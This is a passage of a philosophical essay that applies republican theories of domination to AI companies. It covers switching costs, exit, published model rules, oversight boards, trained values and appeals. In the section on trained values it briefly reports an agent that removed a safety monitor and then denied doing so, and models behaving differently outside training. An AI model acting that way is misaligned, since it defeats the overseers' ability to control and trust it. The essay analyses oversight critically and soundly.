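Pettit therefore seems to face a dilemma. If unorganised people can have power together, any small group of neighbours has power over each of us. If they can't, citizens don't control the state, and the state dominates them. Simpson rejects the reply that the threat from neighbours is too slight to matter, and suspects that readers in rich and stable countries underestimate how easily a crowd can form.

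Pettit replied in 2026 that citizens can act together only where they have a ready-made plan. They have such plans for voting, bringing a case or joining a march, where each can expect others to play their part, but not for turning on one person. In an example he takes from Lovett, drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together, but those rules give them no way to attack cyclists together. Kolodny objects that the people could simply stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the government doesn't give citizens a plan for ceasing to check it.

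This is persuasive about a lone cyclist but less so about an unpopular minority. An election already gives a majority a way to coordinate, and they can use it to choose a party that has promised to persecute the minority. Pettit proposes entrenched rights to protect against such majorities, but those rights would also depend on people's willingness to defend them.

Lovett's own answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, depends on whether a group is a "latent team", one whose members have already worked out how to act together or are just about to. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces a latent team, because any diner who objects to him can expect the staff and the other diners to help remove him. The professor whose students all despise him usually doesn't face one, because a student who charged the lectern would expect no help from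 the others.

By this test the Dalit is free in the reformed village, where nobody could count on help in attacking him. But he is free because his neighbours have become decent, which looks like the kind of protection that Pettit rejects. Lovett could say that the others' unwillingness to help is an outside check on each villager. That would protect the Dalit if one villager turned hostile, but not if they all changed their minds at once. Simpson seems right to conclude that nobody can be free without some reliance on other people's civic virtue, even if his stronger claim that republican freedom is impossible goes too far.

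An AI company differs from the village and the lecture room because it already has someone entitled to give the order, staff whose job is to carry it out, and software that closes accounts. Everyone who works there may be decent, but a new chief executive could use all of this on the first day. Rival companies are in the same position as the translator's agencies and would dominate the bookkeeper only if they had an understanding to shut her out.

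A company's defenders could still use Simpson's conclusion that people with strong enough inner restraints don't threaten anyone's freedom, because the company might claim to be run by such people. But Simpson shows only that people must rely on virtue where no institution can protect them, which is no reason to rely on it where an appeals tribunal would be enough.

### Carers, giants and generals

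Some critics think that even a lone and obvious power is often harmless. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives apart from them. Marilyn Friedman, one of the feminists who raised the objection about carers, points out that any persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings. She proposes counting only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. Eva Kittay, who writes about dependency, similarly thinks that a carer's greater power dominates only when the carer abuses it.

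On either proposal, a company that had never misused its power over an account would not dominate the account's owner. The complaint against AI providers would then cover only particular abuses, not the power itself. Victoria Costa's reply to Friedman, which the encyclopedia also reports, shows what this would miss. A woman may avoid her husband's violence by pleasing him or keeping out of his way. He doesn't interfere with her, so Friedman would apparently have to say that he doesn't dominate her. Friedman would also have to say that an AI company doesn't dominate a journalist who drops a story about it because she needs its assistant to do her job.

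Much of the attraction of Kittay's proposal also comes from facts about care that don't apply to companies. A patient may want a nurse who acts out of affection, and constant supervision could spoil that. Nothing similar would be lost if the bookkeeper could appeal against the closure of her account. Someone could therefore accept Kittay's view of nurses and parents and still want outside checks on the company that runs a care robot.

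In a more remote example from Gerald Gaus, a former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus has never heard of the general, who never intends to use the missiles. Pettit's theory seems to imply that Gaus became freer on the day the general gave them up. Gaus finds this hard to believe and would say only that he had been less secure than he thought.

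Lovett would exclude the general, because he thinks domination exists only among people who have to take one another into account when they decide what to do. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this limit because people can be in someone's power without knowing it. Taking the master into account is a common symptom of domination but not a part of it. Bryan accepts that the general makes people less free and treats him as evidence of weak institutions. If one man can keep a private nuclear arsenal, governments have failed to track weapons and enforce the law.

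Bryan gives the same answer to Paul Sagar, who argues that Pettit's theory would make almost everyone unfree because OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could sharply raise its prices. Bryan argues that neither competition nor global regulation effectively constrains OPEC, Google or various other multinationals, so they do have the power to interfere with people's freedom around the world. Better international rules and limits on market inequality would reduce this power. But Bryan admits that the more protections a society puts beyond the reach of ordinary politics, the fewer choices it leaves to its voters.

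Both views allow a regular user's complaint against an AI provider, since that user has every reason to think about what the company might do. The views differ over people who don't know that they depend on the provider. A job applicant may not know that an AI model will screen her application, let alone which company can alter the model. Lovett's limit might exclude her, while Bryan's view includes her. Bryan's view handles this case better, because it is odd to excuse a company because it has kept out of sight.

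Bryan's view does make domination common, but a common complaint can still be useful if somebody could do something about it. Polluted air affected nearly everyone in some cities, and that was a reason to pass laws against it.

### Whether the wrong is having a superior

Kolodny, who objects to inferiority more than to power, thinks both sides have misidentified what is wrong with slavery. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit's 2026 paper answers, he gives three ways one person can stand below another. The other person may have power over her, have more power over third parties than she has, or receive more respect for no good reason. The difference also has to show in how they relate to each other. The stronger person might use or welcome the advantage, or the weaker one might submit by fearing its use or feeling grateful that it isn't used.

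Kolodny adds that such a difference is not a serious wrong if something tempers it. The difference may be brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape, or the two people may be equals in some more basic way.

Pettit illustrates the contrast with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted his power, Pettit thinks Kolodny would have to say that her problem was solved. Republicans would say that it lasted until the law changed. Pettit thinks Kolodny would also have to say that Nora could end her inferiority by refusing to submit. He finds this troubling because it would make people who stayed submissive partly to blame for their inferiority. But Pettit may overlook that a society that respects husbands more than wives would still rank Torvald above Nora, whatever the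 two of them felt.

Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. Pettit replies that Torvald already has his power in the actual world. Pettit doesn't claim to have refuted Kolodny's ideal. He thinks slavery is wrong for several reasons, and that he and Kolodny have each identified one of them.

The difference matters when people rely on companies. Pettit can easily say that the bookkeeper's provider dominates her. Kolodny allows only human superiors, so he has to look for a person behind the company, as he looks for the officials behind the state. But he also says that inferiority arises only in genuine relationships, and the bookkeeper has never met the provider's chief executive, who doesn't know she exists. If she feels neither fear nor gratitude, and the chief executive doesn't relish the power, Kolodny seems to be left with only his lesser complaint, about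 alien power. His theory works much better for a software developer who has to plead with a particular executive for access to a model.

The two theories may also require different remedies. Kolodny thinks officials could avoid being other people's superiors by meeting conditions such as using their power only for impersonal reasons, following their own rules, and answering to the public. Pettit says it is unclear whether a constitution must force officials to meet these conditions or whether they could simply choose to. On the first reading, an AI company would need a regulator or tribunal. On the second, a code of conduct that its executives sincerely followed might be enough, though on Pettit's view it would leave users as dominated as before.

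Kolodny's complaint covers some cases that Pettit's does not. Suppose strict laws prevented the owners of AI companies from interfering with any user, but the owners still had far more influence than other citizens over what the public read and believed. Kolodny could object to that advantage directly, because he counts having less power than others over third parties as one of three sources of inferiority. Pettit could object only if the owners' influence gave them a power to interfere with people, or undermined citizens' equal share in controlling the government.

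These philosophers would disagree most about a machine that acts on its own and treats people well. If it was very unlikely to interfere, Carter and Kramer would say that people had lost almost no freedom. Pettit could still call it a master, but Kolodny would not consider it anyone's superior.

People might still thank such a machine for sparing them, worry about its moods and avoid contradicting it. Kolodny would count this behaviour as submission if the machine were a human being. A machine that talks like a person could well trigger the feelings he traces to animal pecking orders. He would have to say that these people were mistaken about their position, even though they would behave just as a human master's inferiors do.

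## Whether being able to leave ends the domination

Pettit and his critics could mostly agree that a power is less serious when the people under it can easily leave. Kolodny lists ease of escape among the things that temper inferiority, and on Carter and Kramer's view a user who could move elsewhere without losing anything would have little to fear from her provider. Defenders of AI companies can therefore argue that customers who dislike one company can go to another. This is a better argument than appealing to the companies' good intentions, because the threat of losing customers, unlike a master's kindness, is a check from outside the company. How well it protects people depends on what they would lose by leaving and what they would find elsewhere.

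### Dependence as the cost of leaving

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. He measures this dependence by how much they would lose by leaving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who can easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on her present one for her employer to dominate her.

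Lovett's theory originally also required one party to have more power than the other. He dropped this condition in 2022 because of Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other. The change could matter for an AI company's largest customers. If a bank and its AI provider could do each other equal harm by ending their contract, each might dominate the other under the revised theory, though neither would under the original.

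Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, makes the fullest republican case for markets. He thinks Pettit's followers rely too heavily on political remedies such as regulation and unions, and he revives Adam Smith's older view that a craftsman with a thousand customers is obliged to all of them but doesn't absolutely depend on any one. Taylor argues that leaving can replace complaining, since a supplier who loses customers has to improve even if nobody explains what was wrong. It can also make complaints more effective, because an employer who knows that the staff could go elsewhere has a reason to listen. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that paid less than the going wage would lose its workers at once, so it would have no power over them to abuse.

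Taylor knows that real markets fall short of this. Exit restrains the powerful only if the law lets people leave, they can afford to, and the abuser loses something when they do. He would have the state break up monopolies, inform workers about other jobs, and give people capital grants and perhaps a basic income. He generally prefers these measures to direct regulation of workplaces, because officials who police relations between managers and staff need discretion, which they can also abuse.

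In one of his examples, which fits AI assistants quite well, a diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant gives the chef a lot of discretion. The chef doesn't dominate him, because he could have eaten elsewhere and they both understand that the chef will serve sushi. The bookkeeper who lets an assistant choose which vacancies to show her might be in a similar position if she could easily switch to another assistant. But she can't judge the assistant's choices the way the diner can judge his food by tasting it, because she doesn't see the vacancies the assistant leaves out.

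People leave only over treatment they notice. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy in 2026 that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Customers who didn't know their answers were worse would have had no reason to switch to another model. The policy could also have made it harder to build one for them to switch to.

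### What a provider can take

If a customer notices that her provider is making her worse off, she will still stay if leaving would hurt her more. The provider can therefore impose any loss smaller than her loss from leaving, but if it tries to impose a larger one, she can leave. Her loss from leaving is S + dT, where S is the one-off loss from moving, d is how much worse off she would be each month with the best alternative, and T is the number of months she is planning for.

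Suppose a firm with eight staff sells software that checks building surveys for mistakes. The software uses one company's AI model, which costs the firm $10,000 a month. Switching to a rival's model would take 400 hours of programming at $100 an hour, or $40,000, and the firm would lose $20,000 in sales during testing. The rival's model is just as good and costs the same, so d is zero and leaving costs $60,000. If the firm plans two years ahead, its provider can raise the price by almost $2,500 a month, or 25%, without giving it a reason to leave.

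If the rival charged $1,000 a month less, moving would save the firm $24,000 over the two years. Leaving would then cost $36,000 overall, so the provider could raise its price by at most $1,500 a month. The provider could also impose the same loss by slowing its service or banning certain uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Pansardi, raises the possibility that one party's power and the other's cost of leaving are not separate, and in this example both come to $36,000.

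The firm can reduce that sum by preparing to leave. If it spent $1,000 a month keeping its software compatible with a second model, moving might cost only $12,000. Over two years, it would have paid $24,000 to reduce its provider's power over it by four-fifths.

Now suppose that every provider introduces the same surcharge for firms that resell its model's work, and that this costs the firm $5,000 a month, or $120,000 over two years. Moving to a rival would still cost $60,000 and would no longer save anything. The best way out might be to run an open-weight model on rented computers. If this model were weaker and cost the firm $3,500 a month in lost business, leaving would cost $144,000 over two years ($60,000 to move and $84,000 in lost business), so the firm would stay and pay the surcharge. Without an open-weight model, its only alternative would be to stop selling the software, so the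 providers could take nearly everything the software earned.

No single provider has gained power in the second case, because one that imposed $60,000 more than its rivals would still lose the firm as a customer. As with the translator's agencies, Pettit could say that the providers together dominated the firm only if they had an understanding to act as one. Competition can therefore protect customers from the whims of any one company without giving them a say over terms that all the companies share.

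The calculation leaves out harm that moving cannot undo, such as a provider's use of the firm's data to build a competing product. It also holds only if the provider wants to keep the firm as a customer. A provider that doesn't can close the account and make the firm bear the whole cost of leaving. That cost will be higher if the firm has only a few days to prepare, as Windsurf did.

### Rivals, prices and models on a laptop

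Leaving has become easier because several companies now sell highly capable models and prices have fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The drop in cost is most useful to customers who can manage with last year's abilities, which more suppliers can now offer cheaply. A customer who needs the best model may still have only one or two companies to choose from.

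The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Smaller models can run on personal machines. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. Someone with a local copy can keep using it whatever its maker later decides. Loeber points out in *Sovereignty in the Age of LLMs* that a firm still has to train and publish the model, and that users don't know how the firm arrived at its parameters. A local copy therefore protects people from price rises and closed accounts, but not from a bias the maker built in. The largest open-weight models also need far more computing power than a laptop has, and a few cloud companies own most of the machines that can run them.

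Other obstacles come from the software that customers build around a model. A programmer may be able to switch a product to another model in a few minutes, but checking that the product still works can take weeks, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions. VKTR, a trade publication, suggests that as models become easier to replace, customers may instead become tied to the systems around the models.

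Some suppliers may even gain when a customer fails. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) look at the companies that joined the startup programme Y Combinator in summer 2025. Nine out of ten had built their business around AI, and nearly all of these depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. All three also sell their own applications. In Taylor's terms, such a supplier may lose very little when it loses a customer that was also a competitor.

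Ramzanali and Wheeler also discuss Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from many companies. In May 2026 they expected SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to buy it. They warn that Cursor and xAI would then have an incentive to favour each other. A tool that makes it easy to change suppliers offers less protection if one of the suppliers owns it.

For individuals, the greatest loss in leaving may be their history with the assistant. The bookkeeper could probably save her letters and give another assistant a summary of her heart condition. It would be harder to transfer what the first assistant had learned from two years of corrections, such as which employers she avoids and how firmly she likes to answer them. She may never have written any of this down. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a feedback loop in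 which a company that knows more about its users can serve them better, and so attracts more users and data. Users may be tied to the company while believing they could easily move to another chatbot. Laws can require companies to hand over personal records, but this helps only if another assistant can use them.

A gig driver who has spent years earning a good rating generally has to leave it behind if she moves to another app, which gives her a reason to put up with worse treatment. This complicates Taylor's 2017 argument for welcoming Uber, which was that its drivers were independent and so escaped possible domination by taxi firms.

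### How many customers have moved

Businesses often try more than one AI supplier. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, found that most of its large business customers were using more than one AI platform in June 2026. The share using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points in a month. According to Dataiku's *AI switching problem*, 55% of chief information officers say their companies have changed language models at least once, mostly to cut costs. Dataiku sells AI software to such companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

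Market shares have also changed quickly. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports a survey of about 500 businesses. The share using Anthropic's Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 62% in September 2025 to 56% in March. Claude gained far more than OpenAI lost, so many businesses must have added Claude without giving up OpenAI, or have been new to AI.

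Payment records also suggest that much of the change came from new customers. jingwho's *The Great AI Switching* uses data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards. From March 2024 to February 2026, the share of Anthropic's customers who had previously used another AI provider fell from 78% to 34%, while Anthropic's share of first-time buyers rose from 13% to 65%. The share of OpenAI's customers who had previously used a rival rose from 2% to 20%. Even customers who had used another provider may not have left it, since a company can pay for two.

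Having two suppliers makes it easier to leave either, as the example of the survey-checking firm shows, but only for work that both can do. A company that uses one model for programming and another for customer service might find it expensive to replace either.

There is much less evidence about the size of switching costs. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a venture capital firm's survey of large companies, concludes that switching costs are rising and favour the suppliers that companies chose early. It also finds that many OpenAI customers still use older models because these work well enough. This may be a sign of high switching costs, but satisfied customers would also keep using the older models. The R Street Institute says that businesses building on large models all complain of high switching costs, but it gives no figures.

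The best evidence would come from customers who had to switch. After a supplier withdrew a model, researchers could record how many hours businesses spent rebuilding, what sales they lost, and how long they took to restore the old quality. When one company raised its prices and its rivals didn't, the share of customers who stayed would also show how many found it more expensive to leave than to pay the increase. Such studies would need to separate customers who left from those who added a second supplier.

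An experiment could offer individual users money to switch to a different assistant for three months. Half of them, chosen at random, would be able to take their history with them. If the others demanded much more money to switch, the difference would measure how strongly their history ties them to their provider. The results for people with little money or technical skill would matter most, since an average could hide the users least able to leave.

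These users may even lose protection when others leave. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that when richer families take their children out of a bad state school, the school loses the parents whose complaints would have been most effective. Taylor accepts this, and thinks easier exit can weaken the most vulnerable at first, then strengthen them once they can leave too. Large companies that keep several AI suppliers have little reason to campaign for a fair appeals procedure at any of them. An individual with one assistant may need that procedure more but have less influence.

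### Leaving one master for another

Several republicans think that even being able to leave easily would not make people free. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, Gourevitch defends this view in the case of workers who can leave any one employer but not all of them. Hoeksema extends it to digital platforms, because users who left one would still have to deal with the same few companies through the public services that rely on them.

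Breen and Hirvonen (2022), in *Workplace Democracy and Republican Freedom*, add that quitting is a poor way to deal with everyday mistreatment. Because workers lose so much by quitting, threatening to quit makes sense only as a last resort. A basic income would help people leave a bad job for a better one, but only if better jobs existed, and workers with fewer skills would have less chance of getting them. Breen and Hirvonen argue that workers also need a say in how their firm uses its authority.

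Their objection also applies to AI, although most AI companies lack a manager's authority over a person's whole working day. A user is unlikely to change assistants because of one unexplained refusal, and the next assistant may refuse the same request. If all the main companies forbid their assistants to discuss drug doses, the bookkeeper can switch from one to another and still not get an answer.

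Taylor replies to Gourevitch that workers could use capital grants to start their own businesses and so no longer need an employer. Bryan thinks the self-employed can still be unfree, and borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a garment worker who has to own her sewing machine to get work but can't make a living with it on her own. Similarly, the survey-checking firm owns its software but needs somebody else's model to run it. A grant would not let the firm train a model as good as the best, which Konwinski says costs billions of dollars, but it could help pay for computers to run an open-weight model.

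A slave who could choose a new master every morning would probably live better than other slaves, because masters would have to compete for him. He would still be a slave if each master could do anything to him until the next morning. If he could instead walk away at any moment, no master could make him do anything the others wouldn't also demand. Taylor's theory then implies none of them dominates him. Gourevitch would say he is still unfree, because he must serve somebody and has no control over the demands all the masters share.

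Both seem partly right. Being able to leave easily can end domination by a particular company, at least in matters that its customers can see. But it doesn't give people control over an industry, and a few companies could still change their terms at about the same time. Taylor's own theory allows for other remedies. He discusses the Anaconda copper company, almost the only employer in Butte, Montana, and concedes that unions and other protections may have been the best remedy there if the government couldn't create competition. AI customers have far more choice than Butte's miners had, but far less than Smith's craftsman with his thousand customers.

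### Doing without AI

In work that Breen and Hirvonen discuss, Birnbaum and De Wispelaere distinguish two kinds of exit from a job. "Strong exit" means having enough money to move to a better job, and "radical exit" means being able to stop working altogether. Similarly, someone might be able to change AI companies at will but unable to do without AI.

In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) thinks the second kind of exit is becoming impractical as companies build AI into everyday systems. He contrasts this with the early internet, which ran on shared protocols that nobody owned, so people could leave one service and build another. He treats open-source models and models that run on people's own machines as exceptions. But running a private model wouldn't help someone whose bank uses a different one to assess her.

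Nobody appears to have measured how many people could still avoid AI without giving up too much, and the number will vary by activity. Cohen's test for whether someone has a real choice, which Bryan uses, is helpful here. Under it, an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the first option and particularly bad. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti suggests that an option is unacceptable if it requires sacrificing a basic need.

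By this standard, a man who writes his own letters has an acceptable alternative to an assistant, even if it takes him all evening. The translator whose agencies all require her to correct AI drafts may not have one, if her only other choice is to leave her trade and she can't make a living in another. A pupil whose school sets all its homework through an AI tutor could refuse to use it, but she might fail the course. In principle her parents could move her to another school, but that wouldn't help if the other schools did the same or the family couldn't afford to move.

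Public services can leave people with even less choice. Suppose a benefits office lets people apply either through an AI system or with a clerk at a counter. Someone who distrusts the system can queue for two hours at the counter, which is inconvenient but acceptable. If the office closes the counter, he can avoid the system only by giving up the benefit, which he may need to pay his rent. If a model scores every claim, even an open counter doesn't let him avoid AI, because the clerk sends his form to the same model.

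In that case the office is the AI company's customer, and it may have many good suppliers to choose from. The office could switch models because another one was cheaper, or because claimants complained about the scores. But the claimant can't make the office switch, and he can't take his claim to a different office.

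## What counts as control over those who run AI, and over AI itself

A benefits claimant who can't go to another office needs some control over the one he has, and over the company that supplies its AI model. Republican theorists set a strict standard for this control. Lovett holds that powerful people don't reduce domination at all by restraining themselves. Pettit, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires outside checks that remove the option of interfering, replace it with a worse one, or keep the powerful party from considering it.

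AI companies have announced many limits on what they and their models will do. Some are plainly self-restraint, but others are harder to classify because outsiders can use them or because the company has built them into the AI.

### Published rules for models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and a smaller number are firm limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers direct their own applications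 within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both OpenAI's boundaries and the developer's application.

Users therefore control much of the model's everyday behavior, but on terms that OpenAI sets. If the bookkeeper's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, she could tell it to be blunter or to argue one side of a question, but she couldn't change the firm limits.

Some of OpenAI's promises would matter to her. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it will never use its behind-the-scenes instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. It also says it intends to train its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue. If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT will not promote vacancies for firms that pay it to do so. The company adds that a public document helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake.

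This is an advantage because a user who caught her assistant hiding vacancies could point to the promise, and a consumer protection agency might treat the breach as deception. The agency would then be the outside check, and it would have a promise to enforce. But OpenAI could avoid enforcement by changing the promise first.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from different departments approves the final version. The company invites public comments and says it has made many changes because of them, but it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that the October version no longer has separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI also decided alone to move its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from a level that users can't override to one that they can, though this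 may make little practical difference.

Anthropic publishes a similar document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have, and its listed authors include several Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Doug Belshaw complains on his blog, Open Thinkering, that Anthropic chose the experts, the values and their order of priority, and gave the affected communities no decision-making power. He thinks this matters more because Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for the British government's website.

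Making the company's constitution hard to amend, as the American one is, might constrain the company, but who has the power to amend it matters more. Parliaments can amend most statutes by a simple majority, and voters still have some control over parliaments. A republican can therefore accept Mowshowitz's view, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that it is much too early to make amendment hard, because the text is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly.

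Judging by his earlier work, Lovett would give published rules more credit than Pettit does. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the rulers, but Lovett thought they would reduce domination because the rulers could no longer do whatever they liked. Pettit would object that the other groups still have no control over the rules. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution fail even Lovett's easier test, since no independent judge enforces them.

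### A court that the company built

In 2020 Facebook set up something like a judge, the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts. The Board ultimately received more than $200 million, according to Stanger. Under the company's own rules, the Board's decisions about particular posts are binding, but its recommendations on general policy are only advice. In January 2025 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting or warning the Board.

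People whose posts the Board restored got a remedy that no moderator could refuse them. But like the Australians who won their Robodebt appeals, they won only their own cases, and the body they had beaten still controlled the general policy. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own watchdog can limit the cases the watchdog hears and end its work at any time.

Stanger makes the same objection to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American standards body that would test models before release for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Models would eventually have to pass these tests to be released in the United States. He based the proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Stanger thinks this would be much better than the improvised government interventions of 2026, but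 expects it to fail as the Oversight Board did.

The comparison is too hasty. Stockbrokers can't abolish or ignore FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI standards body with the same legal footing would be an outside check even if AI companies funded it, although it might be reluctant to offend them. Stanger's other objection is stronger. A model could pass every safety test while its users still had no way to appeal against the company's decisions or take their history to a rival.

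### Values trained into a model

OpenAI and Anthropic also use the documents they publish to guide training, so they are trying to make the models themselves behave well. It isn't obvious whether values that people have trained into an AI count as an outside check on it or as a master's good character.

There is a reasonable case for calling an AI's values an outside check, because they come from people, who can test them before release and retrain the AI if they don't like the results. A slave owner's kindness is his own, and his slaves have no way to instill it. In this respect, training resembles a law that sets up a public agency and limits what it may do. A well-trained AI might also never consider harming anyone, which would meet Pettit's standard, under which a check can work by keeping the powerful party from thinking of interfering.

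But a restraint that came from outside may no longer be an outside check. A master may owe his good character to his parents and teachers, but they are not still controlling him when he is forty. Once an AI is at work, trained values restrain it only through its own dispositions. The people who chose those values are also seldom the people subject to the AI's power. The bookkeeper had no part in training her assistant, just as a slave had no part in his master's education.

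Trained values alone therefore look more like good character than like an outside check. They can still support an outside check if people keep the ability to correct the AI. Under the new Spec, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models should support people's efforts to oversee, correct and shut them down, and should report signs that something has gone wrong. If people could correct a model only because it was willing, they would be like slaves whose master had promised to free anyone who asked. They would have an outside check if they could also stop the model even if it resisted, because they controlled the computers and could manage without it, and the model's willingness would then make that check easier to use.

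Managing without the AI can be the hardest part of controlling it. In the example of an AI that runs a whole benefits programme, officials had an off switch but couldn't use it without stopping everyone's payments. A second system, or enough trained clerks to take over for a month, would have given them more control than better values in the first system. Either would also have given them more control than fixing the AI's motives, which leaves open who decides what those motives should be.

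If only the company can correct its AI, the company may be a master over users even though the AI is not. Users share in the control only if a body that answers to them can make the company correct a model, or stop it from retraining one for its own purposes.

Training doesn't yet work reliably. OpenAI says its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the latest version, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss situations that come up only when millions of people use a model. A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason and then act differently elsewhere. Constantin notes that a week before the October revision, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. According to an article in Lawfare, a constitution for an AI works only if the developer succeeds in training the model to follow it, including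 in situations nobody anticipated.

Character can also matter. The political theorist Melvin Rogers argues that republicans rely too much on external checks. He draws on nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, who wanted legal limits on white power but also wanted white Americans to stop regarding black people as worth less. Laws could punish some abuses without changing that attitude.

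An AI has no comparable history of contempt, but Rogers's argument is a reminder that checks cover only part of what powerful agents do. No tribunal could review every answer an assistant gives. The model's honesty protects users in the exchanges that nobody reviews, but on Pettit's view this protection does not make them freer.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and a share in the rules

Suppose the bookkeeper's provider decides that its assistant will no longer help people write complaints about their employers. To have some control over this decision, she would need four things.

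She would need notice early enough to object or to finish a complaint she had begun. She would need reasons specific enough to dispute, not just "a change in policy". She would need an appeal to a tribunal that can reverse the decision and that the company can't overrule or close down. After Robodebt, it also seems wise for the tribunal's rulings to apply to everyone in the same position. She would also need a share in making the rules, at least through representatives. Otherwise the tribunal could only apply the company's own rules, and she would lose whenever the company had followed them.

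Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, shows why giving people reasons is not enough to give them control. She imagines a dictator who explains to his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand his actions better, but nothing forces him to act in their interests. She thinks efforts to make AI systems explainable have the same limit. People probably can't hold anyone accountable for a decision without an explanation of it, but the explanation doesn't give them the power to change it.

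Maas is equally doubtful about voluntary consultation, because developers who ask the public to help design a system can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to ignore. In a chapter of her dissertation written with Aarón Moreno Inglés, Maas uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation". On the lowest rungs, authorities merely educate or manipulate citizens. In the middle, they consult citizens but don't have to act on what they hear. At the top, citizens share the power to decide or hold it themselves. By this measure, OpenAI's requests for comments on its Spec belong in the middle, even if the company takes them seriously.

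She proposes "participation teeth", her term for legally enforceable rights to participate. She and Moreno Inglés point out that the European Union's AI Act leaves participation largely to companies, which should involve outside groups "when relevant" or "where appropriate". They would require developers to work with a trained, independent person or body who would suggest which groups to include and check that the developers took account of them. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

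The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that public participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. He thinks participation is worth these drawbacks where power is coercive or affects the whole of people's lives, but he thinks AI creates no new coercion. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive if people can no longer opt out of it.

Himmelreich's objection is convincing for a picture-editing tool, and few people would want to attend meetings about one. It is weaker for benefits offices and courts. He accepts that these are already coercive, so his own test seems to favour public control there. That control might come through a legislature and the courts, which would be cheaper than design workshops and involve more people.

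In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Seth Lazar (not Orlando Lazar, who writes about micro-domination) argues that the power people exercise through algorithms can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to someone with the authority to use it.

Maas's dictator might pass the first of these tests and part of the second, but he has no authority. Robodebt's end was justified, since governments may recover overpayments, but its method was unlawful. Notice, reasons and appeals are mostly matters of procedure, and a share in making the rules is one source of authority. Seth Lazar differs from Pettit mainly over ends. If citizens properly controlled an algorithm that served a foolish aim, Pettit could say that it didn't dominate them, but Lazar could still call the power improper.

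He also stresses that the algorithms connecting people online can watch what they do and respond immediately. This creates a problem for any system of appeals, because a jobseeker can't appeal if she never noticed that the assistant left out a vacancy. An outside body would have to look for such omissions on her behalf, perhaps by sending the assistant thousands of test requests and comparing the answers.

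### What the law provides in December 2026

American states have concentrated on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This partly turns self-restraint into an outside check, because the company can now be penalized for breaking its promise. But the company still writes the framework, and can revise it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Employees who work on safety can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger.

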